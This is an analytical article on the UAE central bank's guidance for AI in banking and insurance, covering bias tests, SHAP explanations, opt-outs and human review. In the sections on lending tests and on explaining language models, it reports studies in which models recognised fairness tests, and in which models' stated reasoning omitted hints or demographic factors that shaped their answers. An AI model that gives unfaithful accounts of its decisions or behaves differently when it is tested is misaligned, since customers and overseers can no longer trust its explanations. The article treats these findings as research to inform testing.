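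Hadef & Partners reads the recommendation to mean that firms should test for bias at least once a year and after material changes. This reading is safer and probably the intended one, because a firm that never checks whether a system has become discriminatory won't know to withdraw it.

The word "materially" applies only to changes, so read literally, the guidance calls for a test for even a small upgrade. A fraud model that retrains itself every week might need 52 tests a year. A firm could argue that routine retraining isn't an upgrade, but automating the test would be better.

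The note doesn't specify a measure of fairness or a passing score. The CBUAE's *Big Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the 2021 guidelines, is a little more specific. It recommends that institutions set their own definition of a fair model, and that no group be systematically disadvantaged without "a clearly documented justification". It also suggests checking how often a model produces false positives and false negatives.

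### A worked bias test

Suppose 1,000 people in Group A and 500 in Group B apply to a bank for loans. In Group A, 700 would repay, and the bank's model approves 560 of them along with 40 who would not. In Group B, 250 would repay, and the model approves 200 of them along with 25 who would not.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Which group does worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 60% (600 of 1,000) | 45% (225 of 500) | B |
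| Good borrowers approved | 80% (560 of 700) | 80% (200 of 250) | Neither |
| Bad borrowers approved | 13% (40 of 300) | 10% (25 of 250) | B, slightly |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 35% (140 of 400) | 18% (50 of 275) | A |

Depending on the row, the model discriminates against Group B, treats the groups equally or is harsher on Group A. The arithmetic is the same throughout. The results differ because 70% of Group A would repay, compared with only 50% of Group B.

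One outside test is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies devised for hiring. Under the rule, it is a warning sign of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. *MASCA* (2025), a paper on a credit-assessment system built from several language models, applied the rule to loans. In the example, Group B's approval rate of 45% is only 75% of the other group's 60%, so the model fails. It would pass if it approved 15 more people from Group B.

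The rule has no legal force in the UAE, and it is a poor final test for lending. A perfect model would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else, which means 70% of Group A and 50% of Group B. Its ratio would be 0.71, lower than the flawed model's. To approve 60% of Group B, the bank would need to make 300 loans, at least 50 of them to people who would not repay, which would hurt those borrowers as well as the bank.

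But the bank shouldn't stop at the second row either, because Group B's lower repayment rate might itself have an unfair cause. If the bank had charged Group B higher interest in the past, more of the group's members would have defaulted, and a model trained on those records would rate them as riskier borrowers even though the higher interest caused the extra defaults.

The second row is also the hardest to fill in, because the bank has to estimate how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could check whether they repaid loans from other lenders, or approve a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. The first row requires no such estimate, so it is useful as a warning sign, though it can't establish whether the model is biased.

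Bias is also harder to detect in small groups. With 1,500 applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. If Group A had 40 applicants and Group B had 20, the same approval rates would mean 24 approvals and 9, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A finance company that splits its customers by nationality will have many groups of about that size. It could pool several years of data, though the model may have changed over that period.

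The ratios also don't measure how much a refused applicant would have to change to be approved. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out that a model can approve two groups at equal rates even when refused applicants in one group would have to improve more than those in the other. For example, refused applicants in one group might need to earn AED 500 more a month, while those in the other might need to earn AED 3,000 more.

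Insurance needs different measures. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that neither equal average outcomes nor equal error rates is appropriate for premiums, which are supposed to reflect expected claims. A motor insurer could instead check whether, among customers charged the same premium, average claims costs are about the same for each group. For decisions on claims, a more natural measure is the share of valid claims rejected in each group, since a valid claim deserves payment whoever makes it.

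A bank can nearly always find a fairness measure that its model passes, so it should choose one before it sees the results. It should also write down how large a gap between groups would make it act. For a credit model, I expect the bank to give most weight to how good borrowers in each group are treated, and to use differences in approval rates as a prompt to investigate. An examiner would find this written record much easier to assess than a bare statement that the model was "fair".

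Axxion lists manipulation as part of the same recommended test, but none of these figures would reveal it. To detect it, a firm would have to look at what its systems say to customers, perhaps by reading a sample of chatbot conversations.

### Inputs that stand in for sex or nationality

Withholding sex and nationality from a model often doesn't prevent discrimination, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Someone who sends money to Manila every month is more likely to be Filipino than someone who doesn't. A gap in employment may indicate maternity leave. A model that is never given a customer's sex can still learn to mark down people with such gaps, most of whom may be women.

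Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, measured this kind of leak in a well-known set of Taiwanese credit card records. They removed sex from the data and tried to predict it from what was left. The prediction scored 0.65, which means that, given one man and one woman at random, it would correctly pick out which was which about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Marital status, age and credit limit were among the strongest stand-ins for sex. The leak is modest, and it doesn't by itself show that a lender using the data would treat women unfairly.

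A bank could run the same check on its own inputs. If employment gaps strongly predicted an applicant's sex, the bank would then have to test whether they also predicted repayment among women and among men separately. If they didn't, the bank would have little reason to keep them. If they did, it would have a justification to document, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

Removing gender from a lending model can make it unfair. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lender whose model used neither race nor gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, so women paid more than their risk justified. Adding race and gender to the model would have corrected both errors.

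A UAE bank would struggle to adopt that remedy because the Consumer Protection Regulation forbids gender discrimination in lending. It can still use applicants' sex to test the model for bias without including it as an input. The position on nationality is less clear, because the Regulation doesn't name it and "minority" is hard to apply in a country where most residents are foreigners. A bank may have a legitimate reason to ask how long an applicant's residence visa lasts, but that doesn't justify treating two people with the same visa differently because of their nationality.

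### What recent tests of AI lending found

Language models make proxies harder to spot because they bring in associations from their training that the bank didn't put there. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations. They made a copy of each application with the same income, loan and debts but the details of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. They then asked the models to approve or deny each version and give reasons.

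Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 20.6 percentage points, denying about 55% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34% of the copies. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, so a test of approval rates alone would not have detected the large gap in its reasons. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51% of those from Hispanic areas and 8% of the copies.

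Telling the models to be fair didn't reliably reduce bias. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood, its average gap fell from 12.0 points to 5.6, but when they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner, the gap rose to 14.1. A firm that adds an anti-bias instruction to its system still has to test the result.

These figures probably overstate the danger for a bank with a good system. The prompts stated each neighbourhood's minority percentage, which few banks would do, and left out credit scores, so the models had little other information. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

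Newer and larger models did better in a different test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. The applications were identical except for names that suggested the applicant's race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

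That is encouraging, but the loan tests used only 12 credit files and weren't sensitive enough to rule out a small bias when models ranked applicants side by side. Names are also a weaker cue than a stated minority percentage, so the two studies are compatible.

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the models ranked applicants equal every time when their files were identical except for the name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. When the models were asked afterwards what the request was for, their responses described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. An outside tester who uses such obvious pairs may learn only that the model ranks identical files equally. Disguising the test among applications of varying quality gives a better idea of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

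In the loan tests in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), several models showed the opposite bias, favouring women or minority applicants without mentioning it in their reasoning. Some were also influenced by the applicant's language proficiency, which matters in the UAE, where many customers write to their bank in a second or third language. These studies don't show whether a particular UAE bank's system is fair, but they suggest that the bank should test the whole system, with its real instructions and local applications, and check the reasons as well as the decisions.

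### Where the data came from, and how the model copes with strain

Section 5 recommends that firms use accurate, relevant and up-to-date data, keep an audit trail, and know the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it has been changed. Suppose an insurer buys a model that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. If the photographs came from a country with cheaper labour and different cars, the model may undervalue claims in Dubai. The insurer is more likely to notice this problem if it knows the source. If the supplier later finds that it labelled some photographs wrongly, the insurer can also work out which of its models were trained on them.

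Representative data helps with only some kinds of bias. A credit model trained mainly on salaried employees may misjudge freelancers, and adding more freelancers to the data could fix that. But if loan officers used to refuse good applicants from one group, a model trained on a complete and accurate record of their decisions would learn to do the same.

The 2021 guidelines recommend that institutions archive the original data, record each version of a model and keep this information for at least five years. Axxion, a vendor, recommends that firms log every high-impact decision with the inputs, model version, output, confidence score, time and action taken. This list is not from the central bank, but a firm that finds a fault will want most of these records to identify whom the fault has already affected.

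Firms should also stress test their AI systems, partly to find biases and unintended consequences, according to Out-Law. A bank could give its credit model a thousand applications with every salary cut by a fifth, to see whether it still ranks borrowers sensibly. It could also test a chatbot with misspelled questions in dialect from customers who are angry or trying to trick it. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal much about how either system handles these conditions, because it uses the kind of case the system already handles well.

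### Monitoring a model that nobody has changed

Section 6 recommends continuous monitoring, in line with the Model Management Standards. Monitoring helps a firm catch model drift, in which a model can become less accurate as customers or economic conditions change. For example, a bank that used to serve salaried staff may start attracting delivery riders, or a job in a once-stable industry may no longer suggest that a borrower will repay.

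Averages can hide drift that affects one group. Suppose that a year later, the model at the bank with Groups A and B approves only 160 of the 250 good borrowers in Group B, down from 200. The approval rate for all good borrowers falls from 80% to 76%, which might not worry anyone, but the rate for good borrowers in Group B falls from 80% to 64%.

A borrower may also take many months to default, so a bank that waits for defaults will learn that its model has drifted long after it approved the loans. In the meantime, it can watch for earlier signs, such as a sudden rise in applications from one industry or in the share of refusals that staff overturn. Neither proves that the model is failing, but either is a reason to check it. The 2021 guidelines recommend that institutions decide in advance what would make them retrain or discontinue a model.

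Axxion reports that firms should also test automatic updates from suppliers before implementing them. An insurer could keep 500 old claims with known correct outcomes and run them through both the current and new versions. If the new version rejected 30 claims that the current one rightly approved, the insurer would want to know why before switching. It could also run the new version alongside the current one for a few weeks without acting on the new version's results. Neither method works if the supplier changes the model without notice.

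The central bank also recommends that firms periodically bring in independent outsiders to challenge their use of AI. The word "challenge" suggests more than checking that the paperwork exists. A useful outsider would take a sample of rejected claims and try to show that they were wrongly rejected. The note sets no interval for these reviews, and a small exchange house with one chatbot could reasonably hold them less often than a bank that automates its lending.

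### What it takes to stop a system

In 2021, the CBUAE and its fellow regulators asked institutions to be able to "promptly suspend" their material AI applications, for example during a cyberattack or a malfunction. The 2026 guidance replaces "promptly" with "immediate" and recommends that firms be able to stop any AI system, not only material ones.

Axxion argues that firms need a technical control, not just a written procedure, to be able to turn off a model immediately. One such control is a feature flag, a setting that turns off part of a program without a reinstall. The central bank doesn't prescribe the technology, but Axxion's point is sound, because a firm that has to ask a supplier in another time zone to turn off a model can hardly do so immediately.

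Switching a model off is easier than replacing the work it does. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 motor claims a day and its model settles 900 of them without human help. If a claims handler can settle 20 a day, replacing the model would take 45 handlers. With only ten to spare, the insurer's backlog would grow by 700 claims a day and reach 3,500 after a five-day week. Axxion says the fallback to human handling should not interrupt service. It also says most insurers have neither the off switch nor the fallback, but gives no figures to support this.

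Few insurers will keep 35 idle handlers in case a model fails, but there are cheaper fallbacks. An insurer could return to the previous version of the model, if it doesn't have the same fault. If the fault lies only in the rejections, the insurer could let the model keep approving small claims and send every rejection to a person. Or it could use simple rules for a few days, such as paying any claim below a set amount that comes with a police report. The insurer needs to test each fallback beforehand with the staff who would have to run it.

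Stopping a system also has drawbacks for customers, which vary by system. Without a credit model, applicants wait longer for an answer. Without a fraud model, a bank has to let more suspicious payments through or block more genuine ones, and either could hurt customers more than a model that has become slightly less accurate. A firm should therefore decide in advance how bad a fault has to be before it stops each system, and who can make that decision at night. The note recommends not keeping a system that discriminates. It gives no deadline, so a bank might try to repair its credit model while people reviewed every refusal, but the longer that took, the harder it would be to say that the bank had followed the advice.

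### Reporting a failure within four hours

Some AI failures can also fall under a binding rule, the central bank's Operational Risk Management Regulation (Circular 1 of 2026), because it covers operational risk in general, including technology failures. The regulation came into force on 14 September 2026 and applies to all licensed institutions with legal personality (Rasheed, 2026, *UAE Central Bank Redraws Operational Risk Management Rules for Financial Sector*).

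According to Crowe's *UAE Central Bank Operational Risk Management Regulation* (2026), a firm must notify the central bank within four hours of an event that significantly affects, or may significantly affect, the "continuity or integrity" of its critical operations. The firm must follow up with a summary report within 24 hours, giving the likely impact, its response and when it expects to return to normal. Under the earlier standard, the CBUAE's *Article 10* (2018), banks had 24 hours to make the first notification.

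Critical operations are those whose disruption could seriously harm customers, the firm or the financial system. Depending on the firm's business, they include payments, access to accounts, salary processing and cards, according to *New UAE Central Bank rules target outages, fraud and cyberattacks* (Rasheed, 2026). Suppose an update makes a bank's fraud model block a third of all card payments from 6 p.m. on a Tuesday. The bank would have to notify the central bank by about 10 p.m. and send its summary report by Wednesday evening. If it didn't notice the fault until 9 p.m., it would have an hour left to give notice, unless the four hours run from discovery. Crowe doesn't specify when they start.

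The Regulation also gives some legal force to the advice about fallbacks. A firm's board must approve a limit on how much disruption each critical operation can tolerate. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE financial institutions face tougher resilience and outsourcing requirements under new rules*, the firm must then test whether it can stay within that limit in "severe but plausible scenarios". If card payments depend on a fraud model, losing that model is an obvious scenario to test. Crowe adds that firms must test their continuity plans for critical operations at least once a year. A bank with no workable substitute for the model could break these rules, even though the AI note only recommends being able to switch the model off.

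A firm might have to report switching a model off. The insurer with 3,500 unsettled claims, for example, might have to report the backlog if it had listed claims payment as a critical operation, even though it followed the central bank's advice by stopping a faulty model. That shouldn't discourage it from stopping the model, since it might have had to report the fault anyway.

Biased decisions fit the Regulation less well. A credit model can wrongly refuse women for six months without interrupting any service or appearing to malfunction. The bank could be required to report it if lending is one of its critical operations and unfair refusals damage the "integrity" of that operation, but this is a strained reading. The 2018 standard also covered events with a significant impact on a bank's profitability or capital, which might have included a model that approved thousands of bad loans. The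 new deadline, as Crowe describes it, depends on harm to critical operations. A bank is therefore much more likely to have to report an AI system that stops card payments for an evening than one that refuses good borrowers for months.

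## What should customers be told, and how can an AI decision be explained?

In Section 4 of the note, on transparency, the central bank recommends that firms tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and be open about how their systems reach decisions. According to Frederik Bisbjerg, Axxion's managing director, this applies with "greater force" to high-impact decisions. A bank should therefore explain a loan refusal more carefully than the order in which its app lists savings accounts.

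The note recommends, but does not require, that institutions be transparent and tell customers when AI affects them. Gulf News wrongly reported that "Transparency is mandatory" and that customers "must be told". Older rules unrelated to AI do require institutions to tell refused customers some of what they want to know.

### Whether, how and why

A customer who is refused a loan may want to know whether the bank used AI, how the AI works in general, or why the bank refused her in particular. The bank can answer any one of these questions without answering the others.

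| What the customer learns | What a bank might write | How strong the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| The bank used AI | "A computer model scored your application" | The note recommends it |
| How the system works in general | "The model considers your income, debts and repayment history" | The note recommends it, and for loans the Consumer Protection Standards require an explanation of the approval process |
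| Why the bank refused this customer | "Your repayments would take up too much of your salary" | The Standards require a reason, and the note recommends that customers be able to ask for an explanation |

The last row matters most to the customer and has the strongest legal backing. Clause 2.1.1.26 of the CBUAE Standards requires a firm that rejects a consumer's application to disclose the reason. The duty is the same whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, so a bank could comply without mentioning AI. A banner on the bank's website about its use of AI would not satisfy the clause.

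The clause doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be. "You did not meet our credit criteria" is arguably a reason, but it gives the customer nothing to check or improve. Clause 2.1.1.34 may help, because a firm that has to assess whether a product is suitable or affordable must give the consumer a free summary of the results. A bank might argue that it owes the summary only to customers who get the loan, because the clause appears under a heading about entering a contract, but the duty to give reasons for a rejection appears under the same heading.

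Financial crime is an exception. If a fraud model flags an applicant, the bank can withhold the reason, and the AI note cannot override that. CBUAE's *Article 2* (2021), the Rulebook's text of this part of the Standards, has a similar exception for deposit accounts. A bank must normally give 60 days' notice and written reasons before closing an account, but it can close one immediately and without reasons if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. An innocent customer wrongly flagged by a fraud model may therefore get less explanation than other customers.

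The podcast Law Update reports that, under a separate regulation, lenders must now give small businesses written reasons for rejecting a financing application, with similar exceptions. CMS's *New SME Customer Protection Regulation marks a shift in UAE Central Bank* says the regulation covers banks and finance companies, and Al Tamimi's *AI in Insurance* (2026) gives its effective date as 13 September 2026. The 2025 central bank law already requires insurers to give written reasons for rejecting a claim.

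### When is a customer dealing with AI?

One sentence at the start of a conversation is enough to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot. If the chatbot later hands the customer to an employee, the bank should say so, since people may share different things with a person than with a program.

Disclosure is less clear-cut when an employee uses AI to draft replies. Hadef & Partners describes the recommendation as covering customers who are "interacting with AI systems". If the employee reads and corrects each draft, the customer is still dealing with a person. But an employee who approves 300 drafts an hour isn't really reading them, and the bank would find it hard to claim that the customer was talking to a person.

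A general description of a system should help customers without helping criminals. A bank can say that its fraud system looks at the size and location of card payments. If it added that payments below AED 900 are never checked, thieves would make many payments just under that amount.

An explanation also lets customers find mistakes. Suppose a clerk enters a salary of AED 30,000 as AED 3,000. The model may refuse the loan even though it is working correctly, and only the customer is likely to notice the error when the bank gives "low income" as the reason. The CBUAE Standards require firms to tell consumers how to request access to their data and correct it. If a bank has sent incorrect data to a credit bureau, it must correct the data within seven business days of learning of the error.

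### Arabic, English and the telephone

The central bank recommends disclosures in plain Arabic and English. Out-Law writes that firms "must" provide them, which overstates the note. The word is nearly right for banks, though, because the Consumer Protection Standards already require disclosures in both languages. The Standards also require clear wording, a readable font and formats that suit disabled customers.

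According to Frederik Bisbjerg, firms should also offer telephone support in all major UAE languages. That would presumably include Hindi and Urdu, and probably Malayalam, Bengali and Tagalog. He calls the language provisions the most operationally specific part of the note and the easiest for a supervisor to check. For example, an examiner could call the helpline and ask in Urdu why the bank had refused a loan.

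For a large bank with call centres, this is mostly a matter of staffing. A small exchange house might instead use an outside interpreting service or an AI voice system, in which case it should tell callers that they are talking to AI. Whoever answers the call also needs access to the reason for the decision, because an employee who speaks Tagalog but sees only "declined" can't explain much to the customer.

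The reasons also need careful translation. If a bank uses a fixed list of 40 reasons, a lawyer and a translator can check each one in both Arabic and English. If a language model instead writes a new explanation for every customer, the two versions may differ, and nobody will have checked either.

### How SHAP divides up a score

A traditional scorecard is easy to explain because it adds or subtracts points for each fact about the applicant. Modern credit models combine facts in more complicated ways. *What the CBUAE's AI guidance means for credit decisioning in the UAE*, an article from FinBox, which sells lending software, argues that a model that returns only a number cannot easily show which rule produced it. The central bank mentions Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) as a tool firms could use, though it only partly solves the problem.

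SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. For a credit score, the players are the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a starting score.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 60 without information about her debts or missed payments. Adding only the fact that she has high debts lowers the score to 40, while adding only the fact that she missed a payment lowers it to 45. With both facts, the score is 20. Together they lower her score by 40 points, but it isn't obvious how many points to attribute to each, because high debt lowers the score by 20 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second.

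Shapley's solution is to try every order and take the average.

| Order | Effect of high debt | Effect of missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | −20 (from 60 to 40) | −20 (from 40 to 20) |
| Missed payment first | −25 (from 45 to 20) | −15 (from 60 to 45) |
| Average | −22.5 | −17.5 |

The averages add up to −40, the whole fall in the score. The method's main attraction is that they always add up to the whole change, however many facts there are.

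In symbols, the share of fact *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of facts, and *S* is any set of facts that doesn't include *i*. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. |S| is the number of facts in *S*, and v(S) is the model's score using only those facts. The second bracket is the change in the score from adding *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the facts in *S* come before *i* and the rest come after. With two facts, each fraction is ½, which gives the plain averages in the table.

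With 30 facts there are more than a billion possible sets, so SHAP software usually estimates the answer from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

Instead of telling a customer that her debt contributed −22.5, the bank could write: "We could not approve your loan, mainly because of how much you already owe. A missed payment also counted against you." It should include the amount of debt and the date of the missed payment so that she can check both.

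### Where SHAP can mislead

The result depends on the starting score. A model usually can't run with a fact missing, so the software fills the gap with values from a comparison group of other customers and averages the scores. The 60 in the example is such an average. If the bank instead chose a similar comparison group whose members all had high debts, the starting score would be 40. Adding the applicant's debt would then leave the score unchanged, and the missed payment would account for the whole remaining fall of 20. The main reason would change from debt to the missed payment, even though the model and the applicant were the same. A bank should therefore choose its comparison group in advance and use the same one for similar customers.

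Another problem is that overlapping inputs can hide the main reason for a decision. Suppose the model used total debt and monthly repayments, which usually rise together, instead of a single measure of debt. SHAP might give each about −11 and leave the missed payment at −17.5. A bank that reported only the top reason would cite the missed payment, even though debt mattered more overall. Adding together the SHAP values of related inputs before ranking them would fix this. Overlap can also make the software test customers who couldn't exist, such as someone who owes AED 500,000 and repays AED 200 a month, and the model's scores for such people don't mean much.

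The most important limit for customers is that the facts that lowered a score may not be the ones to change. Say the bank approves loans at a score of 50. If the applicant reads that debt was the main reason and pays it all off, her score rises from 20 to 45 and the bank refuses her again. She would also have needed to fix the missed payment, but she can only wait until the model gives it less weight. If the approval score were 42, paying off the debt would be enough.

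SHAP doesn't show how to reach a better score, because it only divides up the past one. Before advising a customer to pay off a debt, the bank should change that figure in her application and run the model again. It could then write, "If you owed AED 20,000 less and nothing else changed, we would probably approve this loan." This is more useful than a ranking but closer to a promise, so the bank would want to add that its criteria may change.

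A SHAP value also doesn't justify a model's decision. If a model deducts points for an employment gap, SHAP will accurately show the deduction whether or not the gap predicts repayment, so the bank still needs the separate tests for bias.

### Why a language model is harder to explain

SHAP suits a model with a fixed list of inputs and a numerical output. A large language model takes in a whole document and produces text, which may differ each time. Researchers can estimate how much each word affected the chance that the model would answer "refuse", but a word's meaning depends on the words around it. Removing "not" from "has not missed a payment", for example, reverses the meaning. A customer would also learn little from being told that the word "monthly" lowered her score by three points.

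The reasons a model gives for a decision may not match what determined it, because the model produces them in the same way as any other text. They will still be fluent and will often sound like something a loan officer would write.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old and the hints were artificial, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a bank's current system would give a false reason. But the results show that a detailed explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

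The lending studies discussed under bias also found problems with the reasons models give. Models in *Biases in the Blind Spot* left sex and race out of their stated reasoning, and Mistral-7B gave vaguer reasons for Hispanic areas even though its decisions barely differed. A bank that copied such reasons into its letters would give some customers worse explanations than others for the same refusal.

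A bank can check the stated reason for a refusal by changing the relevant fact. If the stated reason is high debt, the bank can lower the debt figure, keep everything else the same and run the application 20 times. If the model still rejects the application every time, debt was probably not the deciding reason, or at least not the only one. This takes time and money, so a bank is more likely to do it for a sample of customers than for all of them.

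Most lenders would do better to keep the language model out of the decision. It can extract the salary from a payslip, and a conventional model can then produce a credit score that SHAP can explain. FinBox sells a similar system, in which AI agents gather information and a rule engine makes or routes the decision. Its records show which agent and which rule led to each result. That is a good audit trail, but it wouldn't show why an agent misread AED 18,000 on a payslip as AED 8,000. The bank could catch such errors by asking customers to confirm the extracted figures before it scores the application.

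Hadef & Partners advises firms that use another company's model to secure access to the model's documentation and logic in the contract. Without this access, a bank may have to explain a decision to a customer but have no way of finding out the reason for it.

### Is there a right to opt out?

Under the note, firms "should consider" letting customers opt out of high-impact AI decisions, but customers have no right to opt out of any AI decision. According to Al Tamimi, firms should weigh the risk to the customer, fairness and whether an opt-out is feasible.

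Several summaries of the opt-out provision omit the word "consider". RegAlert's *Guidance Note on Consumer Protection and Responsible AI/ML Use* (2026) says that the document "mandates" transparency requirements that include "opt-out rights for high-impact decisions", but the guidance neither mandates these requirements nor gives customers a right to opt out. Al Tamimi first describes the provision correctly but later writes that customers should be able to opt out "where appropriate".

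The separate recommendation on alternatives is stronger. The National reported that alternative arrangements "should be available" to a customer who does not wish to be subject to an AI decision. FinBox says an alternative "has to exist", which again overstates the recommendation. If a bank decides against an opt-out but its alternative is a loan officer who decides without the model, it in effect offers an opt-out. It could perhaps offer less, such as an officer who sees the model's score but is free to ignore it.

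The UAE's data protection law includes a right to object to automated decisions, but it probably won't help many bank customers. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024), the right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't apply if the processing follows from a contract with the customer, if another law makes it necessary, or if the customer has consented. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) also excludes banking and credit data that has its own legislation.

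The law is more likely to cover insurance customers, since most of their data is neither banking nor credit data, although it has a similar exclusion for health data. Even when the law applies, an insurer could argue that it assesses a motor claim under a contract, the insurance policy. A new applicant has no policy yet, but the insurer could ask for consent on the application form.

Customers of UAE banks have a firmer right to avoid AI in telemarketing than in decisions about whether to lend to them. In the same month as the note, the central bank issued a binding regulation on telemarketing. Under that regulation, customers must be able to choose between human agents, robocalls and AI agents, according to Pinsent Masons' *Telemarketing rules set for UAE financial institutions* (2026).

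### Should firms offer an opt-out anyway?

The best argument for an opt-out is that models are worst at unusual cases. A model trained mainly on salaried residents may give a poor score to a freelancer with a large but irregular income, or to a surgeon who moved to Dubai last month and has no local credit history. A loan officer can read a contract or call an employer. The bank can also use opt-outs to test the model. If the customers who opt out repay as well as everyone else, and the model would have refused most of them, it needs to be improved.

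The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has gone further, urging banks to ensure that customers can opt out of generative AI, according to Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks*. Those guidelines aren't binding either, but they ask banks to provide an opt-out, not just to consider one.

The obvious objection to an opt-out is its cost, which depends on how many people use it. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a week and an officer can decide 40. The bank needs one officer if 2% of applicants opt out and ten if 20% do. Most banks won't know which figure is closer until they try, so a trial with one type of loan would be a sensible way to "consider" offering the option.

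Customers also might not do better with a person. Loan officers get tired, disagree with each other and have prejudices of their own, and they are harder to test for bias than a model. Customers who opt out of an AI decision may also leave the bank with less information. The UK consumer group Which? has warned regulators that data gaps can disadvantage people, including those who opt out of data-sharing. Refusing an AI decision isn't the same as refusing to share data, but if the manual review relies on three payslips and the model uses two years of transactions, a careful borrower with a modest salary might be better off with the model.

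Some opt-outs would defeat the purpose of the system. If customers could opt out of AI fraud checks, fraudsters would do so, and an officer can't check a card payment in the second before it goes through. A quick way to reverse mistakes is more useful here than an opt-out.

The case for offering an alternative to an AI decision is much stronger for loans and large insurance claims, as long as customers can realistically choose it. If a bank takes two minutes to decide with AI and six weeks without it, hardly anyone who needs the money will choose to wait.

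## Can a customer have a person review an AI decision?

A customer can ask for a person to review an AI decision, and the central bank recommends that firms allow this, but its guidance note gives the customer no way to force a review. Under Section 7(c), as reported by The National, customers should be able to ask for "human review or explanation of AI-generated decisions". Firms should also have an alternative for customers who do not want an AI decision. If a bank ignores a request for review, a formal complaint will be more effective, because the bank has to answer it.

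The recommendation also covers low-impact decisions, such as an app rejecting a customer's claim for AED 50 of cashback. But the wording "review or explanation" could let a bank send an explanation to someone who asked for a review. It makes more sense for the customer to choose, since an explanation is little use to a person who already knows the reason and thinks it is wrong.

The term "AI-generated" also may not cover decisions that a person approves. If a loan officer signs off on a refusal after reading a model's score, the bank could say that the officer made the decision, so there is no AI-generated decision to review. An examiner might then ask how long the officer spent on the file, to check whether the officer had actually considered it.

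### Why the press calls it a right

The central bank encouraged this reading by announcing that the guidance would ensure that "consumer rights are safeguarded". Out-Law then wrote that consumers are "within their rights" to request human review, in an article that also calls the principles non-binding. Both can be true, because consumers can be free to request a review without being entitled to one. Axxion refers to "the consumer's right to request human review", and Al Tamimi writes that customers "must" be able to request one. Gulf News moves to weaker wording within a single item, saying first that the rules "require" human oversight and then that customers "should be able to ask" for a review.

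A bank can give customers an enforceable right to human review by promising it in their contract. Out-Law reports a suggestion that firms consider whether to include these rights in their terms and conditions. For example, if a bank's account terms promise that a person will reconsider any refusal within five days, an account holder can rely on that promise. The 2025 central bank law also requires banks and insurers to handle complaints in line with their contractual terms. Because the promise would be binding, a cautious legal department might leave it out.

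### Three degrees of human involvement

In Section 7(a) the central bank describes three models of oversight. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Model | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | AI recommends, and a person has full authority to approve or reject | A model recommends refusing a mortgage, and an officer reads the file and decides |
| Human-on-the-loop | AI handles routine tasks alone, while a person monitors the results and can step in | A fraud model blocks card payments, and an analyst watches the alerts and releases genuine ones |
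| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI works without direct human involvement | Software sorts customers' emails by topic |

The level of human involvement should match the risk to the consumer. According to Out-Law, the central bank would reserve the last model for "low-risk, non-material processes with appropriate controls in place". Even sorting emails needs some control. If a customer writes that someone has stolen her card and the software files the message under general feedback, the thief has another day to use the card. A rule that sends any email mentioning theft to an employee would catch most such cases.

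The work people do matters more than the label the firm gives it. An officer who has to approve 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, even when a file includes forty pages of bank statements. The bank can call this human-in-the-loop, but the officer is mostly observing decisions rather than reviewing them. Similarly, a human-on-the-loop analyst can't step in to correct a wrongly blocked payment if the dashboard shows only daily totals.

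### Can a bank refuse a loan automatically and review it later?

Commentators disagree on whether a button for requesting a review is enough when a bank's model refuses a loan and no employee has seen the application.

FinBox, a lending-software company, takes the strictest view, writing that for high-impact decisions the note "expects a person to hold the decision". Under that reading, a button for requesting human review afterwards would not be enough. Hadef & Partners writes only that supervisors are unlikely to accept full automation of credit or insurance decisions "without the possibility of human intervention", which the button might provide. Al Tamimi expects "meaningful human involvement" backed by escalation and review, which could support either view.

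FinBox sells a rule engine that "holds the decision" and can pass a case to a person. A lender that accepted FinBox's reading of the guidance would have to pass every loan decision to a person, which would remove much of the reason to buy the engine.

The best argument against relying on a review button is that a loan refusal is a high-impact decision, which by definition affects the customer "materially". If AI may work without direct human involvement only on "non-material" processes, a refusal that nobody monitors is hard to defend, even if the bank offers a review later, because the review doesn't change how the bank made the decision.

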